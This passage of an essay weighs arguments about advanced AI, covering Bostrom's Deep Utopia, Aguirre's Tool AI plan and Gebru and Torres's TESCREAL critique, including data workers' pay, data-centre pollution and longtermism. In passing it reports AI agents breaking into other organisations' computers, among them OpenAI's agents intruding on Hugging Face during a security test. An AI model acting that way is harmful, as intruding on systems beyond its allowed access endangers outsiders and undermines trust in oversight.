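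If it did, the remedy could be fairly simple. Airline pilots practise flying by hand in case the autopilot fails, and doctors could do the same. Aguirre fears a more general dependence, in which people no longer understand the systems that keep them alive. Practice would help less with that, because people can't practise running systems they never understood.

Losing purpose is different from losing skill, and a better machine can spoil an activity for one person while enriching it for another. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Others kept playing, and Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professionals' moves had improved since superhuman programs appeared.

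In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a world in which machines can do everything better than people. Paid work would disappear, and so would the practical reasons for many other efforts, such as exercising to stay healthy when a pill would work as well. He argues that people would still have pleasure, rich experience and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also survive because they require a particular person, such as visiting a grandmother who wants to see you rather than a robot.

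Amodei makes the simpler point that most people are not the best in the world at anything and are not particularly bothered by it. This is true, but an average nurse knows that her patients would be worse off if she stayed at home. Being needed matters more to many people than being the best, and golf is a poor substitute for being needed. Bostrom's example of the grandmother is a better answer, because people can still need one another's company when they no longer need one another's labour.

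The Vatican raises a harder worry by quoting the novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared people who have learned from childhood "to desire only what machines can give". A child who grew up with a perfectly patient machine as a friend might never want to visit anyone. Bostrom's utopia would then satisfy everyone's wishes but lack something people today have good reason to value.

But loss of purpose is a weak reason to forbid a cure. Rosemary Hogarth evidently valued her work as a doctor, and a machine that could have saved her might also have been better at that work than she was. Even so, it is hard to believe that she should have refused the treatment for the sake of her job.

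### Aguirre's alternative

Aguirre wants to keep most of the benefits and avoid these costs. He thinks AI becomes dangerous when it can act independently, work across many fields and think well, all at or above the level of the best humans. He would ban systems that combine all three abilities and encourage "Tool AI", which can be very powerful as long as people stay in control. Governments would measure the computing power companies use and set hard limits on it. Makers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for any harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce all this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

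Unlike the American bill for a permanent ban, his plan lets humanity decide later to build something more independent, once people know how to do it safely. It also protects self-government, since a person who uses a tool still has to decide what to use it for. The plan does less to prevent the other harms. The program in the Polish clinics was a narrow tool, and it may have eroded the doctors' skills anyway. A government with excellent surveillance tools could become very hard to remove. Regulators would also have difficulty deciding which systems count as tools, since the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 already combined some independence with wide abilities.

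The plan's greatest uncertainty is how much it would delay the cures. Aguirre says that tools can produce them without AGI, and he can point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's narrow system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on AI that acts as a biologist, choosing and running experiments itself, rather than a tool for analysing data. If he is right, relying on tools would delay the cures. Brain tumours kill about 250,000 people a year, so curing them five years later would mean more than a million additional deaths. A delay that long may be justified if it prevents power that nobody could ever take back, but not if it only protects people's jobs and hobbies.

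## Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres on the costs to people now

Anthony Aguirre recommends AI tools because he fears what a superintelligence would do to self-government. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres recommend something similar because they think the attempt to build one is already hurting people. Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until 2020. She says the company fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres, a former longtermist, now considers longtermism deeply harmful. In 2024 Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the online journal First Monday.

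"TESCREAL" joins the initials of seven movements:

- *Transhumanism*, which the other six grew out of or overlap with.
- *Extropianism*, the name of the organised transhumanist movement in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- *Singularitarianism*, the belief that the singularity will do much to bring about a wonderful future.
- *Cosmism*, the hope that people will merge with their machines and spread through the universe.
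- *Rationalism*, here meaning the community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- *Effective altruism*, which uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- *Longtermism*, which gives great moral weight to our effects on the far future.

The paper makes three claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false. The first is historical, that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and it needs documents showing who took which ideas from whom. The second is causal, that the ideas drive the race to build AGI, and it needs evidence that the companies would have acted differently without those ideas. The third is moral, that people alive now are being harmed for the sake of an imagined future. To support it, Gebru and Torres have to show what the harms are, who suffers them, and why the hoped-for benefits do not justify them.

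### The descent from eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people it considered "feeble minded", according to the University of Fribourg. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres think the seven movements belong to it.

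Gebru and Torres's best link between the waves is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But the organisation Globaïa, in its guide to the paper, dates the movement itself to the late 1980s. To establish a link across those thirty years, a historian would have to show that the later transhumanists took ideas from Huxley as well as the word.

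Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survive, citing a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whom they accuse of scientific racism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres adds that Nick Bostrom once wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were "more stupid than whites". Bostrom later apologised for using a racial slur in the message, but Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom has also described the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children as a danger to humanity's future.

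This is good evidence against the people concerned, but it doesn't show that building AGI is a form of eugenics. The worst wrong of the sterilisation programmes was that governments used force to decide who could have children, and building AGI doesn't require that. Rejecting AGI because of Huxley would also be the genetic fallacy. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, but that doesn't make a drug trial that uses Fisher's methods any less sound.

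The same kind of historical argument can be made against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a forum post, traces their talk of a technological millennium to religious and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century. That history may be accurate, but neither it nor Huxley's career bears on whether AI companies mistreat people.

### Whether the ideas drive the companies

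Torres acknowledges in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the ideologies "no less integral" to the race. They helped to start it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind. Sam Altman signed up with a company that hopes to preserve people's brains for uploading, and gave $180 million to a start-up trying to lengthen life.

But researchers wanted machines with human abilities before any of these movements existed. In 1955, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project on making machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Alibaba now aims at superintelligence too, without any obvious connection to Californian transhumanists. The movements' ideas therefore better explain why particular people founded DeepMind and OpenAI than why so many companies now spend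 so much on AI.

The causal claim is also hard to test if almost anyone counts as a believer. In the forum discussion *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a reader challenges a statement, apparently by Torres, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist and that many don't say so because the view is so common there. If silence counts as a sign of belief, no interview could show that an engineer isn't a transhumanist.

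James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, call this conspiracy thinking. In their article *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse critics of imagining a toxic bundle that a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes. They think the label treats a complicated set of movements as one, and they would prefer a left-wing futurism that corrects the flaws of these philosophies and still hopes for liberation through technology. They also criticized the acronym on the podcast Bungacast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

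The argument relies largely on public statements and donations, so "conspiracy" is too strong a word for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky openly belonged to several of these movements. The objection to treating the movements as a single thing is stronger, because people in the supposed bundle want opposite things. As the writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions, such as that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars, but compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech. The comparison counts against the causal claim. A belief in elections doesn't explain why a particular party won, and assumptions that Yudkowsky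 and Andreessen share cannot by themselves explain why some people race to build AI and others try to stop them.

Torres has answered part of this. In 2023 Torres defined a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. According to a later FAQ, not everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters qualifies, and effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare do not. This excludes people who buy malaria nets but still groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen.

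According to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Torres answers that the history those two share matters more than their quarrel. Torres expects the people calling for a slowdown to join the race to superintelligence, which Torres regards as an inherently Western and colonial project, once they believe that AI is safe. This may be true of some of them, such as those signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence who would welcome superintelligence once the statement's conditions were met. But according to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. People who want to stop now can campaign together and argue later about whether to start again.

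### Systems with no defined use

Gebru and Torres have another argument against AGI, which does not depend on anybody's ideology:

1. Engineers can test whether a system is safe only if they know what it is for.
2. AGI is supposed to do anything, so it has no defined use.
3. So nobody can properly test whether it is safe.
4. Building a powerful system that nobody can test endangers people.
5. So researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

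A program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays has a defined task, so researchers can test it on X-rays from patients whose diagnosis they know and count its mistakes. They cannot do the same for a chatbot that gives medical advice, writes software and comforts the bereaved, because they don't know what people will ask it.

In an earlier study, *Gender Shades* (2018), Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These narrow systems still worked badly for some people, but because they had only one task, two researchers could measure the errors and the companies could try to fix them.

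The first step is too strong. Computers have no single use either, and testers can check a general system for specific dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a virus. But they can only check for dangers they have thought of. Tests can also put outsiders at risk, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The argument gives researchers a good reason to prefer a defined system when one would do the job, but it doesn't settle what they should do when only a general one would work.

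### Data work

AI companies pay people to label examples, rate answers and filter out violent material. TIME reported in 2023 that the contractor Sama paid Kenyan workers $1.32 to $2 an hour to read descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

Data work can pay badly in rich countries too. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance. The survey was small and the union hopes to organise these workers, so the results may not represent the whole industry.

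The companies could afford to pay data workers more. Suppose that 100,000 data workers in poor countries each work 2,000 hours a year. Paying them all another $2 an hour would cost $400 million a year. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The raise would cost less than 0.06% of that, so curing cancer doesn't require paying anyone only $2 an hour to read about torture.

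### Electricity and water

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI alone used between 310 and 765 billion litres of water in 2025, including the water power stations used to generate its electricity. The range is wide because companies seldom publish separate figures for AI. Even the upper figure is only about 0.02% of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide each year.

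Some people are affected much more than these averages suggest. PJM, the electricity grid that serves 67 million people in thirteen American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure enough power. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the auction cost for the year beginning in June 2025. That is about $139 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. In 2025, opponents of xAI counted 35 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood where the air was already polluted. The county later gave the company a permit for 15.

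Jaiswal quotes the paper's complaint that the race drains resources from the same marginalised groups it harms. This criticism fits Boxtown well, since residents breathe the fumes and xAI's investors own the product. It fits the PJM bill less well, because rich households also pay it, although an extra $139 per person is a much heavier burden on a poor family.

### Money

The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is more than three times the roughly $212 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. But shareholders would not otherwise have spent this money on vaccines. Much of it would have gone into other businesses or back to the shareholders.

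The complaint is stronger where the money was meant for the public good. If a charity or government funds work towards AGI, it can't spend the same money on clinics. The complaint is also stronger for research, because a scientist who spends ten years on a general system can't spend them on a tuberculosis test. Gebru and Torres argue that the race diverts attention and resources from more useful research. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, mocks the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars that it attributes to Altman. Nobody has given him close to that much, so the figure is better evidence of ambition than of actual spending.

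### How much is due to superintelligence

Some of these harms would occur even if nobody wanted superintelligence. Data centres also store photographs and stream films, and Sama paid Kenyans low wages to moderate Facebook posts, which is unrelated to the singularity. No company publishes what it spends on pursuing superintelligence separately from what it spends on ordinary products, so any division between the two is partly guesswork.

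Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Around $2 billion went on running models for customers, and most of the rest on research and training. If AI used a fifth of the 415 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres consumed that year, and every AI company divided its computing as OpenAI did, research and training would have used about 59 terawatt-hours (415 × 0.2 × 5/7), or roughly 0.2% of the world's electricity. This probably overstates the electricity used to pursue superintelligence, because most companies do less research for each customer than OpenAI did, and much of that research also improved ordinary products. Data centres' electricity use and AI's share of it have both grown since 2024.

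Gebru and Torres could reply that the ordinary products would be different without the race, because companies offer a general model for every purpose when a smaller one would often do. *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), by Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell, provides some evidence for this. It compared general models with models built for one task and found that the general ones could use many times as much energy for the same work. But customers also pay for general models because they do things that no small model can. Some of the electricity that runs chatbots is therefore used because of the pursuit of AGI, and some would have gone to popular products anyway. Low pay for data workers has the weakest connection with superintelligence, since companies paid badly for such work before the race began. The Memphis turbines have a much stronger connection, because xAI installed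 them in a hurry to catch up with its rivals.

### Whether the future excuses the harm

Longtermism seems to make all these costs negligible. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people, compared with the 1.3 billion people living in severe poverty in 2023. If each possible life counts as much as a present one, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth as much as saving 10¹⁸ lives, or 125 million times the number of people alive. Torres concludes in Truthdig that this reasoning permits people to neglect or harm the living for the sake of the future, and asks what actions it would rule out.

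Brennan replies that longtermists treat such results as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions. People who worry about AI expect powerful systems within decades and think they are quite likely to be fatal, so their concern doesn't rest on multiplying a one-in-a-billion risk by 10⁵⁸ lives. Large funders in effective altruism also divide their money between helping people now and protecting the future. Brennan adds that caring about future people is common sense, since most victims of climate change have not been born.

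The first part of this reply is convincing. Häggström, who once used longtermist arguments, now prefers to say simply that AI may kill us and the people we love within years. Even Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to stop AI doesn't require longtermism, though Torres blames it on that view. Someone who is sure that AI would kill all eight billion people alive could accept that risk without counting future lives.

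The comparison with climate change helps longtermists less, because someone with a person-affecting view can support cutting emissions for the sake of the billions of people who will be alive in 2100 whatever we do, and give no weight to 10⁵⁸ digital people who may never exist.

Brennan also criticises Torres for having called for a complete halt to technological innovation. For most of history, half of all children died before age 15, whereas 96% now survive, largely thanks to technology and growth. This is a serious objection to a complete halt, but Gebru and Torres ask only for well-defined systems in their 2024 paper, and these could include new vaccines and better ventilators.

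Talk of the future could also excuse present harm by drawing attention away from it. Gebru and Torres accuse the companies of using "safety" to mean the prevention of an imaginary apocalypse, so that a company can call itself a guardian of humanity while selling unsafe products. Häggström cites two early studies as evidence against the idea that talk of the future generally distracts people from present harms. Erich Grunewald found that attention to present harms rose in 2023 after warnings about extinction filled the news. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about extinction risk supported action on present harms more strongly. Neither study is conclusive, and an individual company may still be using the tactic.

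Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of misquoting Geoffrey Hinton, who said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out the end of his sentence, where he said that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The omission makes him sound much more dismissive than he was. His full sentence also shows that someone can fear extinction most and still want companies to deal with present harm.

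### The argument without the history

If Huxley had never lived and no AI researcher had heard of longtermism, the Kenyan workers would still have a complaint. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Building AI harms particular people now, such as badly paid data workers and the neighbours of polluting data centres.
2. They had little real choice about it, and they gain much less from the work than its owners do.
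3. The companies could prevent the harm or compensate these people at a cost they can easily afford.
4. So the companies owe them that, whatever the future brings.

A company might dispute the second step by arguing that data workers accept their jobs, sometimes because the alternatives are worse, and that anyone in Nairobi with a phone can use a free chatbot. But a poor person's lack of better offers does not make a job fair, and a free chatbot is little compensation for months of reading about child abuse. People in Boxtown were exposed to danger from the turbines without having accepted a job. Sven Ove Hansson's rule would require the practice to benefit each person exposed to the danger, and it is hard to see how the turbines benefited a child with asthma who lived near them.

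Promises of future benefits don't answer this complaint. If superintelligence will create as much wealth as its advocates expect, its builders can afford to pay fair wages and install clean power first. The larger the promised benefit, the harder it is to excuse their failure to do so. Investors can borrow against the gains they expect, but data workers have to pay this month's rent from their current wages, even if superintelligence later produces a cure for ageing.

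The companies usually owe the people they harm better treatment rather than an end to the project. A company that paid everyone well and polluted nobody's air would have met this complaint, even if it was still trying to build a superintelligence. To justify forbidding the project because of present harms alone, Gebru and Torres would have to show that companies cannot pursue it without causing them. Competition is some evidence that they cannot, since a company that waits for clean power may fall behind one that brings in turbines. But a law holding every company to the same standards would remove much of that advantage.

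Such a law also requires that people outside the companies have a say. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises an essay in which James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and let a small group of technologists decide. The people of Boxtown did question xAI's turbines at public hearings on the permit, but the company had already been running them for about a year.
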